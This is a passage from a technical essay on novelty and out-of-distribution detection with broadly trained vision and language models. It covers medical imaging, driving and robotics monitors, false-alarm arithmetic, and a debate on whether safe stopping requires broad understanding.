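Pretraining on the right subject, the obvious remedy for thin coverage, can still leave novelty hard to detect. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several medical models in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*. One of them, FLAIR, which specialises in images of the eye, recognised its known classes, healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic retinopathy, with an AUROC of 94%. But when the novel images showed glaucoma or age-related macular degeneration, MCM on the same model had an AUROC of 53.9%, barely above chance. Two other medical models scored 53.7% and 55.9% on unseen diagnoses in their own tests.

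Newer pathology models do much better, though their results still depend on how similar the novel cases are to the known ones. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated the two most common types of non-small-cell lung cancer as known. Their detector, ZIO, represents each known cancer by averaging the embedding of its name with that of a single example slide. It reached an AUROC of 97.3% on benign conditions that mimic lung cancer, such as inflammation and fibrosis, but 87.0% on rare lung cancers. The best of the five other detectors listed for this test scored 79.7% on the rare cancers, using the same embeddings. The known and novel slides came from different collections, so differences in preparation may also have made the novel slides easier to detect.

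The rare cancers are probably the most important of these cases for a hospital, because a system that fails to flag one as novel will label it as a common cancer.

### The best detector changes with the subject

If coverage varies between subjects, the best way to score an embedding may vary too. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) ran 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that conclusions from natural-image benchmarks did not carry over. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on CLIP with 17 known datasets, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of them. Replacing CLIP with another model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings.

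Their explanation divides an image's similarities to the $K$ known names, $s_1, \dots, s_K$, into two quantities:

$$\text{level} = \max_c s_c, \qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_c s_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} s_c.$$

Level measures how well the best name fits, and sharpness measures how far it stands out from the average name. MCM keeps only sharpness. At a high temperature $\tau$, each exponential in its softmax is close to $1 + s_c/\tau$, which gives

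$$s_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\Big(\max_c s_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} s_c\Big).$$

Raw similarity measures the level directly. At a temperature of 1, the energy score is roughly a constant plus the average similarity, so it barely reflects sharpness.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for three of the known datasets. Every column uses the same novel images, a pool of mostly everyday photographs from ImageNet test sets, including SSB-hard and NINCO.

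| Score | ImageNet-1K | Bird species | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 61 | 23 | 98 |
| Raw similarity | 75 | 2 | 61 |
| Energy | 97 | 21 | 22 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96 | 2 | 0 |
| NegLabel | 47 | 2 | 38 |

Satellite images differ so much from the photographs CLIP learned to match with text that CLIP matches no land-type name much better than the others. Sharpness is therefore low even for known images, and MCM accepts 98% of the novel ones. De la Jara and colleagues also fitted a Mahalanobis distance to unlabelled known images, using CLIP's guesses as labels, and its error rate rounded to 0%. CLIP's image embeddings therefore separated known and novel images almost perfectly, and MCM failed because it relied on the names.

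The same thing may have happened with the almonds. All seven names describe almond products, so an almond would likely fit them about equally well and get low sharpness, while an unrelated image might happen to fit one name slightly better than the others.

Telling a satellite image from a photograph of a seal is easy, so the satellite result doesn't show whether the Mahalanobis distance would detect near-OOD images, such as those of an unfamiliar type of land. The 2% for birds is similarly misleading. In the test by Cao and colleagues, raw similarity had an AUROC of only 73% when both the known and the novel images were birds.

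NegLabel's results depend on its word list. The words its selection procedure chose for very different tasks overlapped by about 90% with those it chose for ImageNet. Relative to MCM, these words lowered FPR95 by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38 points on handwritten digits.

De la Jara and colleagues combine the original score with measures of level and sharpness. They convert each of the three to a percentile among known images and use the lowest, so one unusual value is enough to reject an image. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% on their main tests, which covered ImageNet, CIFAR and handwritten digits, but FPR95 on ImageNet-1K was still 54%.

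### When an encoder represents too much

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that learning more distinctions will eventually make an encoder worse for detection, even though thin coverage suggests that encoders should learn more. In their toy model, which has the same form as the earlier calculation about a 768-dimensional embedding, novelty shifts one of $d$ independent attributes, each with variance 1, by an amount $\Delta$. The detector does not know which attribute will shift, so it scores inputs by their squared distance from the centre. Novelty adds $\Delta^2$ to the average score however many attributes there are, but the standard deviation of the scores for known inputs, $\sqrt{2d}$, grows with $d$.

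Suppose $\Delta = 3$, so novelty adds 9 to the average score, and set the threshold to reject 5% of known inputs:

| Irrelevant attributes | Standard deviation of known scores | Novel inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 85% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 49% |
| 99 | 14 | 16% |
| 999 | 45 | 7.5% |
| 9,999 | 141 | 5.7% |

A detector that rejected inputs at random would catch 5%. Reiss and colleagues prove that the detector's advantage over random rejection shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large.

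Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, uses photographs of birds to illustrate the problem. The known photographs vary in species, pose and background, and the anomalous birds have very long beaks. An embedding of beak length alone would make them easy to detect, but nobody knows in advance that beaks will matter. If the embedding instead includes every attribute that might matter, variation in the others hides the difference in beak length. And if the user cares about unusual poses, beak length becomes one of the irrelevant attributes. Hoshen concludes that a detector needs the smallest set of attributes that includes the relevant one, and that no single representation can suit every task.

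The toy model's weak point is its assumption that novelty changes only one attribute. Suppose instead that novelty shifts every attribute by 0.3, which adds 0.09 per attribute to the average score. With 100 attributes, novelty adds 9, which is less than the standard deviation of 14. With 10,000 attributes, it adds 900 and the standard deviation is only 141, so the extra detail makes detection much easier. More generally, if novelty shifts $m$ of the $d$ attributes by the same amount, detection improves when $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{d}$. A long beak is a single difference, but a new species of animal may well differ from the known ones in shape, colour and texture at once.

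#### Cars and faces

In their first experiment, Reiss and colleagues used medical records with eight attributes, such as age and glucose level. The detector learned from healthy patients and had to pick out those with diabetes. When they added the attributes in order of relevance, detection improved up to the fourth and then got worse with each additional attribute.

They also tested image encoders on computer models of cars and photographs of faces. In each test, they treated one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, as normal and all other values as anomalous. The ordinary detector measured the distance to the nearest normal embeddings. The oracle was a linear classifier. The table gives AUROC in percent for a DINO encoder.

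| Attribute that made an image anomalous | Nearest neighbours | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Car's horizontal rotation | 91.1 | 97.3 |
| Car's elevation angle | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Person's identity | 100 | 100 |
| Facial expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Hair colour | 58.5 | 87.1 |
| Beard style | 60.6 | 94.2 |

The detector found different cars and different people almost perfectly, but it did only slightly better than chance on expressions, hair and beards. The oracle's results show that the embeddings contained much of the information the detector missed.

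Irrelevant detail may not explain the whole gap. In the expression test, the normal faces belonged to different people but all had the same expression, so the training images contained a clue about what should stay constant. Unlike plain distance to the nearest neighbours, a Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the known data vary little, so it might have made use of this clue. Reiss and colleagues point out that all attributes in their toy model already have equal variance, so the basic problem remains after such rescaling. But the toy model doesn't show how much rescaling would have helped with the faces.

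### Do larger encoders contradict the argument?

In the tests by Barkley and colleagues, larger frozen encoders detected novelty better, with no sign of the decline that Reiss and colleagues predict. But SSB-hard and NINCO, the hardest image tests in that comparison, consist almost entirely of new kinds of object. Reiss and colleagues find that pretrained encoders are strongly biased towards object categories over attributes such as expression, and in the toy model a new kind of object would shift many attributes at once. The benchmarks therefore probably do give higher scores for what pretraining already emphasises.

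Labels cannot be the only source of this emphasis, because DINO trains without them. The photographs may contribute, since people usually take pictures of objects.

The almond task gives a rough check of whether model size matters on less familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues fine-tuned two vision transformers on the almond images, ViT-S and ViT-B, which has about four times as many parameters. ViT-B's near-OOD AUROC was eight points higher than ViT-S's with nearest neighbours and two points higher with ViM, but slightly lower with GRAM and more than four points lower with MSP. Size therefore had no consistent effect, though the models were fine-tuned, so this test differs from one with frozen encoders.

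Some results suggest that features learned from everyday objects work on more kinds of images than the argument implies. Hoshen describes an earlier experiment in which distance to the nearest neighbours in ImageNet features worked well on aerial and scientific images. Reiss and colleagues show that image embeddings contain information that a simple detector does not use, but they do not show detection getting worse as encoders grow. Only the toy model and the medical records show a decline. A direct test would run frozen encoders of increasing size on expressions, beards and camera angles. If detection improved there too, the decline would matter little in practice.

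### Telling the detector what matters

Text is the easiest way to give a detector more guidance. Ju and colleagues replaced plain class names with layered descriptions that included diagnostic criteria and the appearance and location of lesions. With FLAIR, a medical model, this raised MCM's AUROC for unseen eye diseases from 53.9% to 66.7%. The descriptions add clinical knowledge of what distinguishes the known conditions, but they help only if the encoder connects those words with the right visual features. With another medical model, they improved detection of unseen diagnoses but lowered AUROC on everyday photographs from 62.9% to 35.1%.

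Labelled examples of the known classes can help where the class names provide too little information. In one of Kahya and colleagues' tests, the novel slides showed breast cancer, which can look almost identical to one of the known lung cancers. AUROC was 91.1% with class names alone, 91.4% with one slide per known class and 95.1% with both. Choosing the slides requires a pathologist's diagnosis, and they show what the known classes look like but not which departures from that appearance matter.

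Labelled examples from outside the known classes do provide that information. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used additional insect species to learn a separate boundary around each known species, and reached an average AUROC of 98.4% on a test with unknown species. Someone had to collect and identify those additional insects. Reiss and colleagues note that a detector trained on outside examples can learn to ignore irrelevant detail, but performs worse if the real novelty differs from those examples.

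Designers can also choose the features themselves. For security cameras, Hoshen recommends representing the type of object, its speed and people's poses, because experience suggests that unusual events differ in one of these. This simple design achieved the best results on three standard video datasets. However, designers must know what kinds of anomaly to expect, and choosing the wrong features can make detection worse than leaving the model's features unmodified. In another of Reiss and colleagues' face tests, unmodified ImageNet features detected an unfamiliar person with an AUROC of 97.5%. Fine-tuning the network to recognise people raised this to 99.9%, but fine-tuning it to recognise the angle of the head lowered it to 72.8%.

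Factory engineers often have this kind of knowledge because they have seen how products fail, but scientists looking for discoveries usually don't. Hoshen's example is Alexander Fleming, who found penicillin after noticing that bacteria were missing around the mould in his dishes. To flag those dishes as unusual, a detector would have needed a feature that captured the bare patches, and nobody yet had a reason to include one.

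## Can a broadly trained model tell a robot or vehicle when to stop?

In practice, using a broadly trained model to stop a robot or vehicle usually involves two models. A narrow one drives the car or moves the robot arm, and the broadly trained one monitors the scene and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The monitor has to handle scenes in which every object is familiar and only the combination is new, a kind of novelty that the image benchmarks leave out.

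### Familiar things in strange combinations

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies. In two of its examples, a Tesla met a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights, and other Teslas braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. A detector of novel classes would correctly accept both scenes, because traffic lights, lorries, stop signs and billboards are all known classes.

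Elhafsi and colleagues recreated these cases in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added out-of-place objects such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane, for 50 anomalies in all. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then reasoned in writing about each item and labelled the scene normal or anomalous. They compared this method with a Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain an object detector is.

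| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The 92% figure is generous because the evaluation counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any point while it was in view, but counted false alarms separately at every check. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, or ten checks, a monitor that raises alarms at random on 22% of checks has a $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or 92%, chance of catching it. But the Mahalanobis distance had almost the same false-alarm rate and caught only 48% of anomalies, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result.

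Most of the language model's errors came from the object detector. When the simulator supplied correct descriptions instead, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. Its reasoning could still be fragile, however. It once judged a stop sign on a billboard to be normal because a car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs", but changed its answer when the objects were listed in a different order.

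The language model was also poor at catching the object detector's mistakes. On ordinary drives it caught 9% of them, compared with 80% for SCOD at a similar false-alarm rate. This is unsurprising, since all its information about the scene came from the detector. A broad monitor of this kind would have to work alongside narrower ones.

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. Sometimes they added an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these scenes, but its alarms did not predict whether the arm would fail. It flagged 83% of failed runs and 90% of successful ones. Spotting scenes that would confuse a person is evidently different from predicting what will confuse a particular robot.

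### Fast embeddings and slow reasoning

Written reasoning takes time that a moving robot may not have. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a fast detector that compares the embedding of the current scene with stored embeddings of scenes in which the robot worked safely. The detector raises an alarm if even the five closest stored embeddings are too different from the current one. The table gives results on the CARLA scenarios. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

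| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of scene descriptions (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
| Embeddings of images (CLIP) | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, written reasoning | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4V, immediate answer | 97% | 27% |

The fast detector was thus at least as good as written reasoning. It also did better in a larger, text-only test about air taxis, where it was 94% accurate with Mistral embeddings, while GPT-4 with written reasoning was 86% accurate.

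But the comparison favours the embeddings in some ways. They had a record of what was normal for the robot, which GPT-4 did not have, and the Mistral version worked from perfect scene descriptions. CLIP's stored scenes also included the test routes. When Sinha and colleagues kept only scenes from other routes, CLIP's false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because it treated unfamiliar streets as anomalies. A car with this monitor would often stop when it drove somewhere new.

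Written reasoning was more useful for deciding whether an anomaly mattered. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 called for a safety response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Sinha and colleagues therefore used the fast detector to flag anomalies and a language model to choose the response. They tried this on a real drone that had to land on a red box. A keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. When another drone was already on the box, the model sent the landing drone elsewhere.

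Finding the objects and embedding their descriptions took about 0.05 seconds on a computer suited to a drone, while GPT-4, queried over a network connection, took 19 seconds to reason. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 1.6 metres in the first case and about 570 metres in the second.

Later work also favours embeddings. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of separate objects in an image with those from normal scenes. Their method matched GPT-4o's performance in CARLA. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that a model's embeddings can help identify unsafe cases that its answers miss. On unfamiliar CARLA scenarios, the verbal answers of two vision-language models identified only about 5% and 39% of unsafe cases, while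 a score learned from the same models' frozen embeddings, with a threshold calibrated on labelled examples, identified about 90% and 88%. Like an oracle detector, this method required examples of what to detect.

### Real roads and robots

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent result on real road photographs. When asked only whether a traffic scene was anomalous, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 70% of the anomalies and GPT-5 caught 77%. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, caught 90.8%, with an overall accuracy of 93.8%. Since half the test images were anomalous, that implies false alarms on about 3% of ordinary scenes. The fine-tuned model took 0.08 seconds per image, compared with 29 seconds for GPT-5.

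But the fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of labelled images from the same collection as the test. Its score therefore measures how well it recognises kinds of anomaly that people have already collected, and it may not do as well on new kinds. Another model also produced the initial labels, which two people then corrected.

Video has proved harder. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1, another 7-billion-parameter model, on clips from the British hazard perception test for learner drivers. It caught 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but also raised alarms in 84 of 180 ordinary five-second windows (47%). The clips are scripted, and Runwal and colleagues expect that ordinary driving could produce even more false alarms. Storing the model's weights in a particular 4-bit format, an engineering choice unrelated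 to the driving task, cut the share of hazards caught in video to 11%, although the same format had worked well on still images.

A monitor may also need information about how events unfold over time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that, in tests of a robot closing a box, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognized at most 7% of successful runs as successful when given a single image. Another system caught every failure, with 13% false alarms. It combined a vision-language model given video with a check on whether the robot's planned movements stayed consistent.

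An unusual scene alone is not a reason to stop, since the car may already be handling it properly. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model predict what the car should do, without showing it what the car did next, and compared the prediction with the car's actual path. On 235 artificially generated clips, this method caught 77% of wrong actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the video in one step, but it also had more false alarms (12% compared with 7%). The comparison needs part of the car's path, so an alarm can come only after the car has begun to act.

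### How many stops would be warranted?

Most of these tests contain far more anomalies than ordinary driving does. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. It catches 70% of the novel inputs and wrongly stops on 5% of the rest, rates close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the road photographs.

| | Stops | Continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Ordinary inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

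Only 70 of the 5,065 stops (about 1.4%) are warranted. On a test set with equal numbers of novel and ordinary inputs, 93% of the same monitor's stops would be warranted. At two checks a second, the 100,000 inputs would last about 14 hours, so the car would stop needlessly every ten seconds on average. Real false alarms would cluster because consecutive images are similar, but there would still be far too many.

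One novel input in a thousand may be too high an estimate. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs from the self-driving car company Waymo for rare and difficult situations. Automatic rules selected 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03%. If 0.03% of inputs were novel, only 0.4% of the monitor's stops would be warranted. Many of Waymo's cases, such as roadworks and cyclists, are difficult but not novel in the sense used here, so true novelty is presumably rarer still.

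Runwal and colleagues set a target of catching at least 90% of hazards, with at least 80% of alarms being correct. If one input in a thousand were hazardous, a monitor meeting that target could raise a false alarm on only about one in 4,400 ordinary inputs. They count the 80% target as met because 82.8% of alarms were correct in a test on photographs of road damage. But 79% of those photographs showed damage, so 79% of alarms would have been correct if the monitor had raised one for every photograph. In the video test, only 38% of alarms were correct. They conclude that the monitor must not yet be a vehicle's only safety layer, because it misses too many hazards.

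A second check can reduce needless stops. Suppose GPT-4 reviewed every alarm in the worked example and did as well as it did on air taxis, confirming 89% of the warranted alarms and 10% of the others. About 62 warranted stops and 500 needless ones would remain, so 11% of stops would be warranted. Runwal and colleagues instead suggest requiring several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, requiring two would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, but would also cut the share of novel inputs caught from 70% to 49%. Errors on consecutive images of the same scene are unlikely to be independent, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

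### What a stop costs

Stopping can itself be dangerous, as in the simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, where anomalies made the car halt in the middle of junctions or on a motorway. In the worked example, there are about 71 needless stops for every warranted one, so stopping is worthwhile only if a warranted stop prevents, on average, more than 71 times the harm that a needless one causes. That could easily be true for a slow delivery robot on an empty pavement, but perhaps not for a car with a lorry close behind it.

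Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, work out the break-even point for robot arms that can stop, reset and try again. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that would fail, $d$ the share of those failures that the monitor catches, $S$ the average cost saved by stopping a failure early and $R$ the extra cost of a needless reset. In simplified notation, the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still pays is

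$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{R}.$$

If one attempt in ten fails and $S$ is 30% of $R$, even a monitor that catches every failure is worth using only if it raises false alarms on less than 3.3% of successful attempts. In their simulations, the limit for a monitor that caught every failure immediately was between 2.0% and 3.3%. A real monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate did worse than never intervening. These limits account only for time and resets, so they would be higher if failures could injure someone and needless stops could not.

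Stopping is simplest for a robot arm that can lock its joints and wait, which a drone in the air cannot do. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a monitor that locked the arm's joints reduced the number of faulty runs that left the safe region from 83 to 19 out of 180, but left tasks unfinished. The monitor used a learned safety function for the arm, not a broadly trained model.

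For a moving machine, an alarm is also useless if it comes too late. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that two detectors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in safety if one raises its alarm too late for a safe response. Sinha and colleagues tested planning for delay in 500 simulated drone flights, in which the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to choose a landing area. A planner that started looking for a route only after the answer arrived reached the chosen area in 15% of cases. One that kept routes available but ignored the delay did so in 23%. Their own planner, which slowed the drone after the first alarm and kept the landing areas within reach until the answer came, succeeded every time.

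Those flights used landing areas fixed in advance. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model instead searched for places to land, such as empty flat roofs. Each search took about six seconds, so the drone searched during normal flight and stored the results. After an alarm, it needed only about 1.3 seconds to plan a route. But some of the suggested places were close to people or cars, so the system also had to check for danger.

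Ganai and colleagues tested a safety check that compares descriptions of nearby objects with a list of possible dangers, such as high temperature or injury to a worker. They used data from a real four-legged robot in a room under construction, where a ladder was safe to approach but a person on a ladder was not. The best embedding model caught 82% of the unsafe cases and passed 98% of the safe ones. The reasoning model o4-mini caught every unsafe case but passed only 70% of the safe ones. Two other embedding models caught 59% and 51% of the unsafe cases, so a robot using them would often have treated a dangerous place as safe.

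## Do broad representations answer the objection or concede it?

The monitors for robots and vehicles put a broadly trained model beside a narrow one and let the broad model decide when to stop. This could rescue the stopping proposal, or it could show that a safe system needs broad understanding after all. Here is the objection in steps:

1. A system that does not understand every situation is safe only if it stops at nearly all the inputs it cannot handle.
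2. It can stop at an input only if some part of it responds differently to that input than to inputs it can handle.
3. If a novel input closely resembles the known ones, a part that has learned only the system's own task will often not respond differently.
4. A part that has learned enough to respond differently to whatever novel inputs may come has broad understanding.
5. Therefore, the system is safe only if some part of it has broad understanding.

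Premise 1 is the stopping proposal, which assumes that stopping is safe. Premise 2 is hard to deny, since the total variation bound is a precise version of it. Premise 3 has good evidence, including the network that could not tell dogs from cats. It needs the word "often", though, because narrowly trained ImageNet classifiers can still do well above chance on very similar novel classes.

*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, argues that a narrow system's own uncertainty is not enough to detect unknown inputs, because "uncertain is not unknown" and unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. Li and colleagues give an extreme example from text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time, but at the usual threshold it also accepted more than 92% of inputs from a different task, which paired questions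 with possible answers.

That leaves premise 4, and whether it is true depends on what "understanding" means.

### Common sense or a safe fallback?

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) make the most direct case for requiring understanding. They believe nobody should deploy a supposedly autonomous system that lacks common sense, which they define as the ability to use everyday knowledge from experience to achieve ordinary practical goals. A system must be able to apply the right facts at the right time, not just know many of them.

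In *Machines like Us*, Brachman and Levesque imagine a self-driving car that meets a traffic light stuck on red and waits indefinitely. It can avoid obstacles, keep to its lane and plan a route, but none of these abilities helps, and stopping can't be the remedy because the car has already stopped. A human driver would soon realise the light was stuck and find a way round the problem.

They kept to this position in a later TechTarget interview, *The need for common sense in AI systems*, although they were cautiously positive about language models. Levesque added that the right principles have to guide a system's behaviour, and that reciting them when asked is not enough. The article also describes an accident in San Francisco in which a car struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi dragged the person about 20 feet without detecting that they were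 caught in its wheels.

But Brachman and Levesque's account allows for a detector simpler than common sense. In their view, people spend most of the day in routines, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work, and turn to common sense when something unusual happens. If noticing the unusual always took common sense, common sense would have to be active all the time, and they say it is not, so something simpler presumably triggers it. They do not say what, and they list how common sense is invoked among the questions that AI research has yet to address.

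Thomas Dietterich, who co-wrote the paper on the familiarity hypothesis, starts from the problem of noticing novelty in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024). He gives an early example of a detector from NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s. One part of its network predicted the steering angle from the camera image, and another tried to reconstruct the image. A poor reconstruction suggested that the predicted steering angle was unreliable.

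Dietterich's team trained a classifier to recognise 54 groups of stream insects, whose numbers indicate how polluted the water is. It was about 90% accurate, but real samples also contain leaves, rubbish and some of the 1,200 or so other freshwater insect species in the United States. With the novelty threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, the system got about 20% of known and 20% of novel items wrong. Dietterich considered it unusable until this was solved. His remedy is for the detector to flag a novel category and for people to collect images of it and retrain the classifier, so the classifier does not have to work out for itself what the insect is.

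According to a project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, AI systems must consider as many variables as possible to detect anomalies and unknown side effects of their actions. This comes close to premise 4, although Dietterich favours detection, and he does not claim that a narrow system can do this alone. He differs from Brachman and Levesque mainly in that they want the breadth in the system that acts, while he wants it in whatever detects the problem, with people supplying the rest.

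### Three meanings of "understanding"

Most of the argument about machine understanding concerns language models. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% said it could. Mitchell and Krakauer link human understanding to concepts, by which they mean mental models of categories, situations and events that include causal knowledge. But *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that they do not define understanding or explain how to test for it.

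At least three meanings matter for the stopping proposal. A system might have *separating features*, so that it represents novel inputs differently from known ones. It might have *concepts* of what the inputs are. Or it might have *a grasp of relevance*, so that it knows which differences matter to its task.

#### Separating features

Detection needs features that separate novel inputs from familiar ones, but a raw image can already meet this requirement. A photograph of a viceroy butterfly, for example, contains the black line that distinguishes it from a monarch, and an encoder cannot add information that the photograph lacks. Containing the information is not enough, however, and a good encoder helps by arranging it so that a simple score can use it.

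This could count as a modest kind of understanding on the account in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026). A system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing and supports reliable predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees and applies to one property at a time. A reliable detector could therefore understand whether an input belongs to the known classes and nothing else about it. Premise 4 would then be false, because the detector would have understanding but not broad understanding.

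Freeborn also suggests that deep learning systems usually have "fractured" understanding, which is reliable in separate areas but lacks general principles to unify them. CLIP fits this description, since it can tell birds from everyday photographs but rates a plain red square as more almond-like than an almond.

#### Concepts

Mitchell and Krakauer's idea of a concept is much more demanding. They argue, for example, that face recognition software does not understand that faces are parts of bodies or what role expressions play in social life. But detecting an unfamiliar face does not seem to require such concepts. In the tests on photographs of faces, a simple distance between DINO embeddings picked out unfamiliar people perfectly. The steam locomotives that matched "submarine" showed that detectors that use class names do not need the right concept either.

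Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set a lower standard. They credit a model with conceptual understanding if it forms an internal feature that unifies the different ways one thing can appear. Their main example is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. Only that bridge produces the feature's strongest responses. The feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge.

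By this standard, a broad encoder may well have concepts of many animals, and concepts become harder to distinguish from separating features. This makes Premise 4 easier to accept, because an encoder with enough separating features for any novelty would probably have very many concepts.

Even so, representing a concept does not guarantee that a detector will flag examples of it as novel. One transformer learned to identify fur seals through pretraining, but a detector on a similarly pretrained, fine-tuned network still classified nearly all of them as known.

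#### Relevance

The objection is strongest if understanding means knowing which differences matter. Hoshen illustrates the problem by asking which image in ImageNet is most anomalous. Excellent encoders exist for these images, but the question has no definite answer until someone decides which kinds of difference count.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a similar problem for a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. She could check how well the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which she hoped to learn from the model. A detector that measures distance from known data faces the same difficulty, because any measure of distance treats some similarities as more important than others. When the measure emphasizes the wrong similarities, the detector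 raises needless alarms, as CLIP did on unfamiliar streets.

However, a designer can decide in advance which differences are relevant, so the detector does not have to. Hoshen describes a dataset in which every normal image shows two screws, two washers and two nuts. An image with two screws, one washer and three nuts contains no unfamiliar object, but the combination is wrong. The method with the best overall accuracy on this dataset ignored the order of the parts and compared how their features were distributed. Its designers knew that the mix of parts mattered and their order did not, so the method needed no information about what a washer is for.

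This works if designers know the task well. It is much harder in an open setting, where the next important difference may be one nobody has considered.

### The case that breadth answers the objection

The main argument for an answer is that a detector has a smaller job than a system with full understanding. It does not need to identify the novel input or decide what to do about it, and a simple distance is often enough. Hoshen reports an experiment in which human proteins were the known class and virus proteins were novel. A frozen protein model turned each one into an embedding, and the distance to the nearest human proteins gave an AUROC of 98.7%. The detector did not have to recognise any protein as viral or predict its effect on a cell. (The model's vast pretraining data presumably included virus proteins, so they were new to the task but perhaps not to the encoder.)

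A designer can also keep the broad encoder separate from the system that acts. The objection implies that some part of a safe system has broad understanding, but that part can be a monitor that only raises an alarm. Such a monitor cannot steer a car into a wall. Its mistakes cause missed or needless stops, which may still be serious but are easier to analyse than arbitrary manoeuvres. The same encoder can monitor many different machines. With this design, the designer can no longer claim that the whole system does without broad understanding, only that the controller does.

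Some of the remaining errors may also have little to do with understanding. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that detectors based on vision-language models fail partly because their measure of similarity between images and text is poorly calibrated and brittle when conditions change, not only because they lack knowledge about novel inputs. The satellite image results support this, since a better scoring method on the same CLIP encoder removed almost all the errors.

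### The case that it concedes the objection

The same experiments also give reason to treat broad representations as a concession. Broader pretraining helped a lot on NINCO, which would be surprising if detection were an easy substitute for learning about the world, and even then it did not fully solve the problem.

With CLIP, detection often depended heavily on being given the names of the novel classes, and generated names worked less well. Someone therefore had to know which alternatives to consider. Better scores do not fully remove this dependence, because the embedding directions that help most with one kind of novelty can make detection of another kind worse. Training on examples of novelty is not a general solution either because, as Li and colleagues point out, each surprise is different in settings such as driving.

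Dietterich's imaginary elephant with wings shows why a detector needs features beyond those used for the classifier's task. A detector that checks for missing familiar features would accept the animal, because its head, trunk and legs are present and the elephant classifier does not use wings. Dietterich concludes that detecting such novelty requires a measure of distance or a model of which features occur together. Either would have to represent wings, which no task about ordinary elephants requires.

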